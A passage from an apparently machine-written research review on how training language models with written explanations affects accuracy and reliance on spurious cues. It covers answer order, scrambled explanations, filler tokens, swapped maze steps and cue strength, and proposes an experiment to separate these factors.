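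| Questions and model | Label only | Explanation-first | Label-first | Explanation-first, scrambled | Label-first, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 34.6 | 69.6 |
| CommonsenseQA, Phi-1.5 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.6 | 19.4 | 72.2 |
| CommonsenseQA, Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 70.6 | 72.6 | 25.8 | 71.1 |
| OpenbookQA, GPT-2 | 60.2 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 41.6 | 70.2 |
| OpenbookQA, Phi-1.5 | 56.8 | 63.5 | 72.5 | 38.8 | 69.5 |
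| OpenbookQA, Gemma-2B | 58.2 | 65.9 | 68.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 |
| QuaRel, GPT-2 | 59.1 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 32.9 | 70.6 |
| QuaRel, Phi-1.5 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 45.3 | 81.0 |
| QuaRel, Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.9 | 78.2 | 20.5 | 76.5 |
| Average | 64.9 | 69.9 | 73.2 | 32.7 | 72.0 |

Label-first training raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 points, and none of that can come from extra computation at test time. Explanation-first training raised it by 5.0 points and did worse than label-first training in all nine comparisons. Some of the nine differences are small, so their consistent direction is more convincing than any single comparison. On OpenbookQA, for example, GPT-2's difference is only 0.6 points, while an accuracy near 70 percent on the 500 test questions has a standard error of about 2 points.

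*Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024) gives a plausible reason for the order effect: small models often write flawed explanations, and these can mislead a model only if it writes the label afterward.

The comparison of orders has a weakness, though. In one example that Wadhwa and colleagues print, the explanation states that the answer is B and then gives the reason. A model trained on such text gives its answer within the first few tokens, so placing the explanation first doesn't make it reason before it answers. If many of the explanations were like this, the experiment provides little evidence about explanations that reach the answer only at the end.

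The order effect has since appeared in a model that answers questions about videos. In *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter InternVL2-2B on 900 examples. The model got worse and became biased toward the last option when the explanation came before the answer, but improved strongly when an explanation of one or two sentences came after it. Adding explanations after the label does not always help, however. The small Qwen model that Shi and colleagues trained on Chinese tasks also did better with the label first, but with either order it did worse than when trained on labels alone.

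### Scrambled explanations and key words

Scrambling the explanations lowered the label-first models' scores by an average of 1.2 points and the explanation-first models' scores by 37.2. The explanation-first models probably often failed to give a valid answer, because they had to write a jumble of words before the label. On QuaRel, where guessing between two options gives 50 percent, all three scored below that, and Gemma-2B scored only 20.5. Models that merely reason badly would not do so much worse than guessing, so the drop may not mean that explanation-first models depend on coherent reasoning.

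The masking experiment supports this reading. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced between 10 and 90 percent of the words in each explanation with a mask token. Models trained to write a heavily masked explanation before the label often produced long runs of mask tokens, sometimes up to the output limit. With 60 percent of the words masked, explanation-first training performed worse than training on labels alone.

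Label-first models kept some of their gain until more than 60 percent of the words were masked. Beyond that, they did no better than label-only models. This is a problem for the broadest form of the supervision account, in which any additional tokens would produce the gain. Masking leaves the length of the training text roughly unchanged, so on that account the gain should have remained.

Wadhwa and colleagues then asked how few words are enough. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write explanations before labels and estimated how much each explanation token contributed to the label with a method called integrated gradients. It moves the token vectors in small steps from a neutral baseline $x'$ to their actual values $x$ and averages the gradients along the way:

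$$\text{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{\partial f\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{p}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here $f$ is the model's output for the label and $p$ is the number of steps. The explanations averaged 36.3 tokens, and the researchers kept the 15 tokens with the highest scores. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, the list includes "strength", "throw" and "faster". They also tried a control using the 15 words closest in meaning to the correct answer according to Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors based on the words that appear near them in news text.

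| Text after the label | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9 |
| Full explanation | 73.2 |
| Full explanation, scrambled | 72.0 |
| 15 key words | 74.2 |
| 15 key words, scrambled | 73.8 |
| 15 words similar to the answer | 64.8 |

The last three rows are probably the most informative result in the study. Text that merely resembled the answer did not help. Because the models got the same number of words in the same position, neither length nor computation can explain the difference of about 9 points.

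A defender of the content view can reply that key words from an explanation are content too, because a model has to represent the relevant part of the input to predict them, even in a scrambled list. Label-first models benefit from learning which words go with the question and its answer, and the results show that they don't need grammatical sentences or a chain of reasoning.

Some of that benefit may still come simply from telling the model which option the letter in the label stands for. In the baseball example, the key words include both the letter B and the word "bodybuilders". Appending only the text of the correct option would have tested this, which the Word2Vec list doesn't do because it supplies words similar to the answer without linking them to the option itself.

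Key words chosen by people were less useful for training than those chosen by gradient scores. On QuaRel, crowd workers picked up to 15 words from each explanation that they thought were necessary to answer the question. Averaged over the three models, training on those words gave 73.4 percent, compared with 69.8 for labels alone, 76.9 for full explanations and 77.7 for the words with the highest gradient scores. The workers' choices covered only 59 percent of the gradient-based list. The content view depends on people mentioning what determines the label, and they may well do so in a full explanation but leave some of it out when asked to shorten one.

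More text doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain, either. *BIRD* (2026) presents a method of writing training explanations for models that handle images and text. The method adds verified evidence for telling the right answer from the wrong ones. Its explanations led to better results than a rival method's, although they were shorter on both models tested, averaging 159.8 tokens instead of 184.6 on one and 119.6 instead of 143.8 on the other.

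### Random words as regularization

The best evidence for the supervision account comes from Shah and colleagues, who trained Mistral-7B to rate conversations on three qualities: how natural the responses sound, how comprehensive they are and how well they stay on topic. They used six collections of conversations, giving 18 combinations of collection and quality. Each collection had 10,000 training and 5,000 test conversations. Three language models rated every conversation under four prompts. The label was the average of the 12 ratings, and one of the three models merged the 12 explanations into one.

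Training on explanations lowered the test loss in all 18 combinations. Without explanations, the models often began to overfit after one pass through the data and their test loss rose, whereas the test loss of models trained on explanations stayed stable over several passes. This pattern is consistent with explanations acting as a regularizer, but a richer training signal could have the same effect.

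To find out whether the explanations had to make sense, the researchers replaced them with random words. They used a mix of all six collections and tested only ratings of naturalness. The errors below are averages over seven test sets, and the last column gives the reduction in error as a share of the reduction from real explanations.

| Replacement for the explanation | Source of the words | Mean squared error | Share of the gain |
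|---|---|---|---|
| None (label only) | – | 0.0179 | 0% |
| Dictionary words | a general dictionary | 0.0168 | 21% |
| Explanation words | all explanations, without function words | 0.0154 | 45% |
| Explanation words, weighted | the same, with frequent words more likely | 0.0160 | 35% |
| Same-score words | explanations for the same score | 0.0150 | 53% |
| Same-score words, weighted | the same, with frequent words more likely | 0.0159 | 37% |
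| Real explanations | – | 0.0124 | 100% |

Dictionary words have no connection to the task, so their 21 percent is the best estimate of what random text does by itself. Shah and colleagues found them about as good as no explanation, or slightly worse, on several test sets. Words from the explanations do better, but they also carry content, since a model that learns to produce "robotic" and "repetitive" after a rating has at least learned the vocabulary of the task. Roughly half the gain came only when the words fit the particular conversation.

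Random text compared more favorably with real explanations on the seventh test set, which consists of 500 expert-rated conversations and is the only one from outside the training mix. Unweighted words from any explanation gave an error of 0.0118, almost the same as the 0.0117 for real explanations and well below the 0.0175 for labels alone. The weighted version gave 0.0141, though, so the close match may be partly luck.

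Random words can help only in a limited way. Suppose every word $w$ comes from a fixed distribution $q$, whatever the input. Once the model has learned to predict words with those frequencies, so that $p_\theta(w \mid x) = q(w)$, the expected gradient of the log-probability is

$$\sum_w q(w)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w \mid x) = \sum_w \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(w \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

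On average, extra random words don't push the weights in any particular direction. Individual words still push them one way or another, and this noise may keep the model from fitting its labels too closely. Shah and colleagues compare it to the noise that developers add to images when they train vision models. A fixed row of dots would not provide this noise, because the model would soon predict every dot with near certainty.

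The study can't fully separate the effect of supervision from that of extra computation, because Shah and colleagues don't say whether the rating came before or after the explanation. If it came after, the random words also gave the model more tokens to compute with. However, the amount of text alone is unlikely to be the cause. When the researchers cut explanations of more than 150 words to various lengths, 25 to 50 words worked about as well as the full text. The explanations tend to open with an overall verdict, which may be the part that matters.

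Shah and colleagues also looked inside the trained models. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, or blocks, and one can convert the output of each into a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The entropy of that distribution,

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\log p(t),$$

is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Models that had learned from explanations had higher entropy in blocks 26 to 31, with the largest difference in block 31. In the last block, their entropy was slightly lower in 16 of the 18 combinations. The researchers suggest that these models consider more possibilities before they decide.

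Another interpretation fits equally well. A model that outputs only ratings needs just a few tokens, while one that also writes explanations has to keep thousands available, which could raise the entropy of its middle layers without any deliberation. Wadhwa and colleagues also found nearly the reverse pattern in GPT-2, on questions that all versions of the model answered correctly. In 80 percent of these cases, the label-first model gave the right label a probability above 0.6 from layer 32 on. The explanation-first model reached that level only after layer 39, and the label-only model only after layer 44. Explanations improved performance in both studies, even though models trained with them settled on an answer later in one study and earlier in the other.

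### Filler tokens and extra computation

Filler tokens more directly test the idea that explanations help by giving the model extra computation. Wadhwa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to output a fixed number of unknown-word tokens before the label. Accuracy rose as the number of tokens increased to about 11, then leveled off and eventually fell. It never reached the accuracy of GPT-2 with real explanations. Extra computation can therefore help a small model somewhat, but it doesn't account for all of the improvement from these explanations.

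Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale with a special pause token, which they left out of the loss so that the model never had to learn to predict it. They pretrained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters, with or without pauses scattered through the text, and then fine-tuned them with or without pauses before the answer. These are results for the larger model, with the better of 10 and 50 pauses:

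| Task | No pauses | Pauses in fine-tuning only | Pauses in pretraining only | Pauses in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |

The second column of results is the most relevant here, because explanation fine-tuning also starts from an ordinary pretrained model. In that column, pauses raised the CommonsenseQA score by 1.9 points, less than the standard deviation of 2.8 to 2.9 between runs. The large gains appeared only when pretraining had also included pauses, and none of the models in the two central studies of the defense were pretrained that way. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to answer quickly, so that it doesn't learn to use the extra positions later.

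Filler does not fully reproduce the computation in an explanation, however. $M$ pauses let the model do more work in parallel, but every path from the question to the answer still passes through only $L$ layers. When a model writes $M$ meaningful tokens, it processes each one before writing the next, which allows about $M \cdot L$ sequential steps. An explanation could therefore help more than filler because it lets the model store intermediate results, even if a human reader would find it unconvincing. Shuffled explanations are the better control for this because the model also has to write them one word at a time.

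Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, worked out what kind of problem filler can help with. Their main example gives the model a list of number tuples and asks whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting modulo 10:

$$\exists\, i, j, k \text{ (all different)}: \quad x_i + x_j + x_k = \mathbf{0} \bmod 10.$$

A model can split the search for three tuples with the required sum into many independent checks. At each filler dot, it adds up one pair of tuples, and a later layer looks for a third that completes the sum. On lists of 12 tuples, a model with 34 million parameters scored 66 percent when it had to answer immediately and 100 percent with dots. Filler can't help in the same way when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

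Learning to use the dots was difficult even for this problem. The model succeeded only when half its training examples showed the pairwise sums written out. Trained on dots alone, it stayed at about 71 percent on slightly longer lists, no better than a model without dots. Training on more natural worked steps, where later steps depended on earlier ones, didn't teach it to use the dots either. Human explanations look much more like those steps than like a table of pairwise sums, and judging whether a post is offensive doesn't seem to require a large set of independent checks.

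Large recent models can use filler without any such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31.1 to 61.0 percent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4 to 36.4 percent for Kimi K2. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences scored about 10 points lower on a simpler arithmetic task. Filler before the question didn't help, as one would expect, because those tokens can't use information that comes after them.

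The computation account is thus more plausible for today's largest models than it was for GPT-3. Pfau and colleagues cite earlier tests in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks, and Zhu and colleagues found that equally long filler left LLaMA-2 at about its label-only accuracy. The effect still depends on the task and the model. Brauer and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 gained only 3 points when it had to recall and add two facts, and another very large model, Qwen 3 480B, didn't improve on addition.

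### Steps from a different problem

The maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with the content view. Models trained only on the paths solved 10.0 percent of new mazes of the kind they had trained on. Models trained to write search steps before the path solved 79.9 percent when the training steps were correct and 83.3 percent when they came from another maze. This difference between correct and mismatched steps was larger for models trained on cave-like mazes, which can contain loops. They solved 56.2 percent of such mazes after training on correct steps and 89.1 percent after training on mismatched ones.

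Swapped steps $e$ have no connection to the maze $x$ or its path $y$, so

$$p(y \mid x, e) = p(y \mid x).$$

The steps contain no information about the path, so the gain of more than 70 points over training on paths alone must come from extra computation or from what the model learned about mazes in general by training on the steps. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the steps always came before the path.

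The equation also suggests why swapped steps sometimes worked better than correct ones. A model trained on correct steps can learn to copy the path from them, so a mistake in its own steps leads to a wrong path, while a model trained on swapped steps has to learn to find the path from the maze itself.

Mixing correct and swapped steps supports this idea. In smaller training sets of 50,000 mazes, swapping a few of the steps lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the researchers swapped more. With nearly all of them swapped, it matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct steps. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. If the steps usually but not always contain the path, a model can't rely on them or safely ignore them.

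The result doesn't carry over to every kind of problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports similar experiments on synthetic school mathematics. On problems longer than those in training, models trained on correct steps did far better than models trained on swapped or heavily shuffled steps. Shuffling alone was less harmful. A model trained with 30 percent of the sentences shuffled solved 75 percent of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25 percent for a model trained without steps. In arithmetic, each step supplies a number that the next one needs, so replacing the steps with those of another problem removes information the model can use.

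### Higher accuracy and reliance on a cue

None of these experiments measured reliance on a spurious cue. Wadhwa and colleagues measured accuracy on test questions from the same datasets as the training questions, so a model could also have scored higher by relying more on natural cues. Shah and colleagues measured test loss and the error of the ratings. The experiments on mazes, school mathematics, pauses and filler measured correct answers. Together, the experiments show that words without sentence structure, and sometimes irrelevant words, can make a model better at a task. They don't show whether such text would have helped GPT-3 ignore sentence length or an "@" sign.

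Shah and colleagues came closest to testing robustness when they trained models on one collection of conversations and tested them on the others, where a cue peculiar to the training collection would fail. For naturalness, real explanations lowered the error in 27 of 30 such comparisons. For example, a model trained on film dialogues had an error of 0.0385 on Amazon product questions without explanations and 0.0162 with them. But the random-word models were trained on all six collections, so their results on those collections don't measure transfer to a new source.

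There are also reasons to doubt that extra computation or regularization would explain a defense against planted cues. Detecting an "@" sign takes hardly any computation, and when the sign predicts every training label, training doesn't push a model with room for more computation to use it on anything else. Regularization prevents a model from learning quirks of individual training examples that don't recur in new data from the same source. A planted cue recurs in such data, so a model that follows it isn't overfitting in this sense. With natural cues, regularization might even do harm, if it keeps a model from learning the rare examples that contradict the cue.

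The shuffled explanations used by Ludan and colleagues give a rough upper limit on how much extra training text and output length could help on their own. They came before the label and were about as long as real explanations, so the model had the same opportunity for extra computation and a similar amount of extra text to learn from. Most of the accuracy gain still depended on explanations that fit their examples.

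A full test would use a planted cue and the four targets compared earlier: an explanation after the label, random dictionary words after it, filler before it, and an explanation before it. If random words after the label lowered the correlation between predictions and the cue as much as real explanations did, that would be strong evidence against the view that explanations help because of their content.

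## Why the two main studies reach different results

Ludan and colleagues found that explanations protect GPT-3 from planted cues, while Ross and colleagues found that explanations often make smaller models worse when naturally occurring cues are misleading. The studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the outcome, so neither refutes the other.

| | Ludan and colleagues | Ross and colleagues |
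|---|---|---|
| Output order | Explanation first | Label first |
| Copies of each training example | One, with its explanation | Two, one with the label alone |
| Cues | Planted, one at a time | Natural, many at once |
| Cue strength (correlation with the label) | 1.0 in the main experiments | About 0.2 for the strongest single cue (calculated below) |
| Training examples | 1,000, with some runs on 4,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
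| Model size | 140 million to 175 billion parameters | 140 to 774 million parameters |
| Measure | Accuracy drop and prediction-cue correlation | Accuracy on hard examples and challenge sets |
| Random seeds | One run reported | Five or ten |

The choice of measure matters less than it seems. Suppose a cue is present in half of the test examples and unrelated to their labels, and the model predicts both labels about equally often. Let $a$ be its accuracy where the cue points to the correct label and $b$ its accuracy where the cue misleads. Overall accuracy is then $A = (a+b)/2$, and the prediction-cue correlation is

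$$\rho = a - b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = A - \rho/2.$$

The correlation is therefore the same quantity as Ross and colleagues' gap between easy and hard examples. For Davinci on e-SNLI, explanations raised $b$ from about 47 to about 75 percent, averaged over the four shared cues. The largest change that Ross and colleagues report on their hard SNLI pairs is a loss of 4.5 points. A disagreement that large needs another cause. Chance is not enough to explain it either, because the gains on e-SNLI appeared with every cue, even though single runs make individual GPT-3 results unreliable.

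### Cue strength

Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one cue, the embedding cluster in e-SNLI, by adding training examples that break its link to the label. If both labels and both clusters are equally common, a correlation of $r$ means that a fraction $(1-r)/2$ of the training examples are counterexamples of this kind. The second column of the table below comes from this formula, and the last column comes from the formula for $b$. The other columns are the study's results for Davinci with 1,000 training examples, and each cell lists the label-only model first.

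| Cue strength | Counterexamples | Accuracy | Correlation | Change where the cue misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 91.4, 86.8 | 0.044, 0.097 | −7 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 85.8, 82.8 | 0.211, 0.147 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 84.2, 87.0 | 0.268, 0.113 | +11 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 81.0, 86.8 | 0.367, 0.130 | +18 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 61.4, 79.8 | 0.769, 0.239 | +45 |

Explanations lowered accuracy by 4.6 points at a strength of 0.2 and by 3.0 points at 0.6. They help from 0.8 upward, and most of the benefit comes at the very end of the scale. Removing the last 50 counterexamples lowered the label-only model's accuracy by 19.6 points and the explanation model's by 7.0. All the main experiments used a strength of 1.0, where the method looks best.

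The crossing point is uncertain because each cell is a single run on 500 test examples, so differences of about 3 points could be chance. The slightly higher correlation at 0.2 also doesn't show that explanations made the model follow the cue, since cluster and label have a correlation of 0.062 in ordinary e-SNLI data, and both models' correlations are close to that.

Natural cues are much weaker on this scale. The z-statistics that Ross and colleagues report can be converted into correlations. If a feature occurs in a share $f$ of $N$ examples, its correlation with a label is

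$$\phi = \frac{z}{\sqrt{N(1-f)}}.$$

SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs, so the strongest cue, word overlap with a $z$ of 140.16, has a correlation of roughly 0.2 with entailment. The word "sleeping" has a correlation of about 0.11 with contradiction, and a feature that barely passes the study's threshold has a correlation of 0.003. In the commonsense data, which has 7,598 questions with five options each, the top cue ("fountain") has a correlation of about 0.02.

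However, a model can combine many weak cues. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues labeled 67.0 percent of SNLI correctly. If its errors are spread evenly over the labels, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, though a better classifier might extract more. Even 0.5 is in the range where explanations did not help GPT-3. So cue strength alone could explain why Ross and colleagues found no lasting protection, but this inference extends a result for one planted cue in one dataset to thousands of natural cues.

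Another problem with comparing strengths this way is that a correlation over a whole dataset combines how often a cue appears with how reliable it is when it does. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every SNLI example containing "nobody is" is a contradiction, so this cue is perfectly reliable, though rare. Complete word overlap is similar. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others. If the labels are equally common, such pairs make up 3 percent of the data, and about 96 percent of them are entailed.

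In MultiNLI, a dataset collected like SNLI but from more kinds of text, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that support the overlap shortcut and 261 (11 percent) that contradict it. The planted data has about the same share of contradicting examples at a strength of 0.8. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, and a model could learn these as a separate exception without giving up the shortcut. If reliability matters more than frequency, some natural cues are strong enough that explanations should have helped. The GPT-3 experiment can't separate the effects of reliability and frequency, because the embedding cluster splits the data into two large groups.

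### Training size

More data made explanations look better in one study and worse in the other. Ludan and colleagues repeated some experiments with 4,000 training examples. To save money, they trained these models for one epoch (one pass through the data) instead of four, and raised the learning rate to 0.2. Every model therefore processed 4,000 examples in total, either 1,000 four times or 4,000 once. The accuracies below are for a perfect cue, again with the label-only model first.

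| Dataset and cue | 1,000 examples | 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, embedding cluster | 61.4, 79.8 | 58.8, 87.6 |
| ComVE, present tense | 93.6, 89.4 | 81.6, 94.8 |
| ComVE, length | 91.4, 89.4 | 83.2, 89.0 |
| SBIC, present tense | 78.6, 77.4 | 65.4, 77.0 |

The table omits SBIC with the length cue because the paper, probably by mistake, prints the same two accuracies at both sizes. The 89.4 for ComVE with the present-tense cue is also doubtful, since the main results list 93.0 for the same setting.

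On ComVE and SBIC, explanations went from slightly harmful to clearly helpful, mostly because the label-only models got worse. Those models lost 8 to 13 points, and their predictions followed the cue more closely. For example, on ComVE with the present-tense cue, the correlation between predictions and the cue rose from 0.074 to 0.316. Ludan and colleagues conclude that more examples make a model more susceptible to a perfect cue. The change in epochs and learning rate could also have contributed.

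One way to reconcile this with the opposite trend for natural cues is that more data adds counterexamples to a natural cue but none to a perfect planted one. *Competency Problems* contains a simple model of how such cues arise. A person who writes or selects examples rejects a fraction $r$ of those that contradict the cue, which leaves a share

$$\frac{1-r}{2-r}$$

of counterexamples among the examples that contain it. The share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but the number of counterexamples grows with it unless $r = 1$. Filtering for a perfect cue is the case $r = 1$, and the number stays at zero. For word overlap in SNLI, the rates that Gururangan and colleagues measured imply about 29 supporting pairs and one contradicting pair in a sample of 1,000. In a sample of 100,000, there would be about 2,900 supporting pairs and 130 contradicting ones.

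A few counterexamples in the training data can greatly affect a model's robustness to spurious cues. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that only 727 of MultiNLI's 393,000 pairs have a non-entailed hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. They then trained models without the non-entailed pairs that had the most word overlap. When they removed 6.4 percent, most pretrained models scored near chance on HANS, but removing as many random examples did no harm.

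The GPT-3 runs at different cue strengths allow a direct test of this explanation. If counterexamples are what matters, moving from 1,000 to 4,000 examples should help the label-only model at every strength except 1.0. As predicted, accuracy rose by 3.0, 5.0, 4.2 and 2.2 points at the four strengths below 1.0 and fell by 2.6 points at 1.0. The correlation with the cue fell at the same four strengths and rose at 1.0.

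But the share of counterexamples matters as well as their number. A training set of 1,000 examples with cue strength 0.6 and one of 4,000 with cue strength 0.9 both contain about 200 counterexamples. The label-only model's correlation with the cue was 0.211 on the smaller set and 0.336 on the larger one. Explanations lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on the smaller set and raised it by 7.8 on the larger.

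The counterexample account also fails to explain the harm that Ross and colleagues observed. It gives a reason why label-only models need less help as the data grow, but not why explanations should make them worse. In the GPT-3 runs with imperfect cues, the effect of explanations didn't consistently decline with more data:

| Cue strength | Effect of explanations, 1,000 examples | Effect of explanations, 4,000 examples |
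|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| 0.6 | −3.0 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| 0.9 | +5.8 | +7.8 |

HANS is another poor fit. It targets the overlap cue, so explanations should help most with 1,000 pairs, which include hardly any counterexamples. But for BART-large, they added only 0.4 points with 1,000 pairs, compared with 2.4 points with 100,000.

More data doesn't always weaken a natural cue, either. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-large, a model related to BERT, on 16 to 512 examples per label. Its HANS score fell from 62.6 percent before any fine-tuning to 54.8 percent after training on 512 MultiNLI examples per label, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs rose from 51.1 to 84.3 percent. On the HANS pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut most directly, median accuracy fell below 10 percent.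 Varying the number of epochs didn't change the pattern, so Utama and colleagues attribute it to the amount of data. Most likely, a model learns a natural cue first and learns its exceptions only after seeing enough of them. For word overlap, the smallest training sets in both studies would be too small for the model to learn the exceptions.

Training length may complicate the comparison further. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs stopped improving around epoch 5, while its accuracy on counterexamples rose until about epoch 10. Ross and colleagues used ordinary accuracy to decide when to stop training. Neither study checked whether learning to explain changes when that accuracy peaks, which would also change how long the model has to learn the counterexamples.

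### Model size and the floor effect

Ludan and colleagues also tested three models much closer in size to the ones Ross and colleagues used: T5-base, BART-base and OPT, an open model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters. The averages below, calculated from the individual results, cover all four datasets and the four shared cues. Each cell gives the label-only model's result first.

| Model | Accuracy without a cue | Accuracy with a cue | Accuracy drop | Correlation |
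|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 71.9, 53.0 | 62.0, 49.7 | −9.9, −3.3 | 0.49, 0.31 |
| BART-base | 68.7, 47.8 | 55.4, 49.2 | −13.3, +1.4 | 0.66, 0.50 |
| OPT | 79.1, 73.7 | 61.7, 62.2 | −17.4, −11.5 | 0.49, 0.30 |

Training with explanations made T5-base and BART-base less accurate with or without a cue, and it barely changed OPT's accuracy with a cue. Explanations appear to protect all three models only when protection is measured by how far a cue lowers accuracy. The clearest case is BART-base on e-SNLI, where the average drop shrank from 30.6 to 2.1 points. This happened only because explanation training had already cut accuracy without a cue from 85.6 to 46.2 percent, which is no better than guessing, so a cue could not lower it much further.

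This floor effect also distorts less extreme results. A fairer measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that a cue destroys. With two equally common labels, that is

$$\frac{A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{cue}}}{A_{\text{none}} - 50}.$$

On e-SNLI, explanations gave OPT little protection from the cues. Its accuracy drop shrank from 22.9 to 13.1 points, but the cues still removed 58 percent of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 62 percent without explanations. Explanations did protect Davinci on the same dataset, reducing the share it lost from 49 to 12 percent.

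The correlation with the cue has a similar weakness. If a model replaced half its predictions with coin tosses, its correlation would fall by about half without the model understanding the text any better. T5-base scored as low as 38.4 percent on CREAK, well below what guessing would achieve, so some of the small models may have failed to produce a usable label. Their lower correlations are therefore not good evidence that explanations protected them from the cue. On SBIC, the correlation rose with explanations, from 0.263 to 0.343 for T5-base and from 0.343 to 0.406 for BART-base.

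For models with a few hundred million parameters, the two studies are closer than their titles suggest. Neither gives much reason to train such models on explanations, and the results of Ludan and colleagues are the worse ones for the method. With 1,000 SNLI pairs, Ross and colleagues found that BART-base kept its ordinary accuracy, scoring 75.4 percent on three labels without explanations and 75.6 percent with them. Ludan and colleagues used the same model, source of explanations and number of examples in the run where accuracy fell to 46.2 percent on two labels.

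So small size alone can't have caused that collapse. Ludan and colleagues trained BART for four epochs at a fixed learning rate and put the explanation first. Ross and colleagues put the label first, included a label-only copy of each example, chose among three learning rates and allowed up to 50 epochs. Any of these differences could have prevented a collapse.

The T5 results are harder to compare because Ludan and colleagues used the standard version, which had already been trained on SNLI, and Ross and colleagues did not. Yang and colleagues found that such earlier training may matter. Their T5-Large models, trained to label and explain, soon stopped improving on unfamiliar datasets as the number of examples grew, while OLMo-7B improved almost steadily up to 128 examples per label. Yang and colleagues suspect that T5 had less to learn because its pretraining included inference datasets.

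Both studies found that larger models benefit more, an agreement that Ludan and colleagues note. Model size is therefore a plausible reason for the different main results. But Ludan and colleagues tested their largest models only on planted cues, and no model above 774 million parameters was tested on natural cues both with and without explanations, so extending the trend to natural cues is again an inference.

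### Output order

Ross and colleagues had the model give its label before its explanation, so the explanation could not affect the label at test time. The losses they found must therefore come from training. For the same reason, they could not have detected any protection that depends on the model reading its own explanation before it answers.

Ludan and colleagues had their models write the explanation before the label, so they can't tell whether Davinci resisted the cues because its weights had changed or because it had written something relevant before choosing a label. With this order, a bad explanation can also lead the model to a wrong label, which might be why BART-base and T5-base did so badly.

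Neither study varied the order, which Ross and colleagues list as a limitation. Wadhwa and colleagues did vary it and found the label-first order better for small models, but they measured only accuracy. The best order might also depend on the task. Gui and Ji (2025) argue in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* that training on answers alone can work about as well as training on reasoning when a task needs only a few reasoning patterns, because the model can infer them from the answers. They expect written reasoning to matter more when there are many patterns. If they are right, order might make little difference for short captions and more for complicated problems, but this too is untested for spurious cues.

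Cue strength is the best-supported cause of the disagreement, because changing it alone reversed the effect of explanations within a single experiment. Changing the training size also reversed the effect on ComVE and SBIC, but the training settings changed at the same time. The evidence that model size and output order contributed is less direct.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the suspected causes, could separate them. e-SNLI is large enough for it, and the embedding cluster would serve as the planted cue:

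| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Training target | Label only, explanation-first, label-first |
| Cue strength | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 |
| Training pairs | 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 |
| Model | A small and a large one from the same family |

With five seeds for each combination, this comes to 360 training runs, as many as Ross and colleagues used on the inference task alone. All runs would need the same stopping rule, and the explanation runs would either all include label-only copies or all omit them. The SNLI test set has about 10,000 pairs, and the planted cue would mislead on about half of them. At an accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error on those pairs would be about 0.6 points for a single run, compared with 2.2 points on the 333 hard pairs. The natural-cue tests could use the same models without further training, because SNLI's own cues would still be in the data.

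If the label-first models resisted a perfect cue about as well as the explanation-first models, output order could not be the main cause of the disagreement. If only the explanation-first models resisted it, the written explanation would have to contribute to the resistance. If training on explanations did harm when the cue was weak, and the harm grew with the training set in either output order, that would reproduce the harm from natural cues with a cue of known strength. If the harm disappeared in the larger model, the results of Ross and colleagues would apply mainly to small models.

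## Whether the cue can pass through the explanation

When the explanation comes first, the model is supposed to process the input before it chooses a label. But the input still contains the cue when the model writes the explanation, so the cue can influence the explanation and, through it, the label. Take a claim from CREAK, "The central organ for helping blood circulate is the Kidney", and suppose all the true claims in the training data were long, as this one is.

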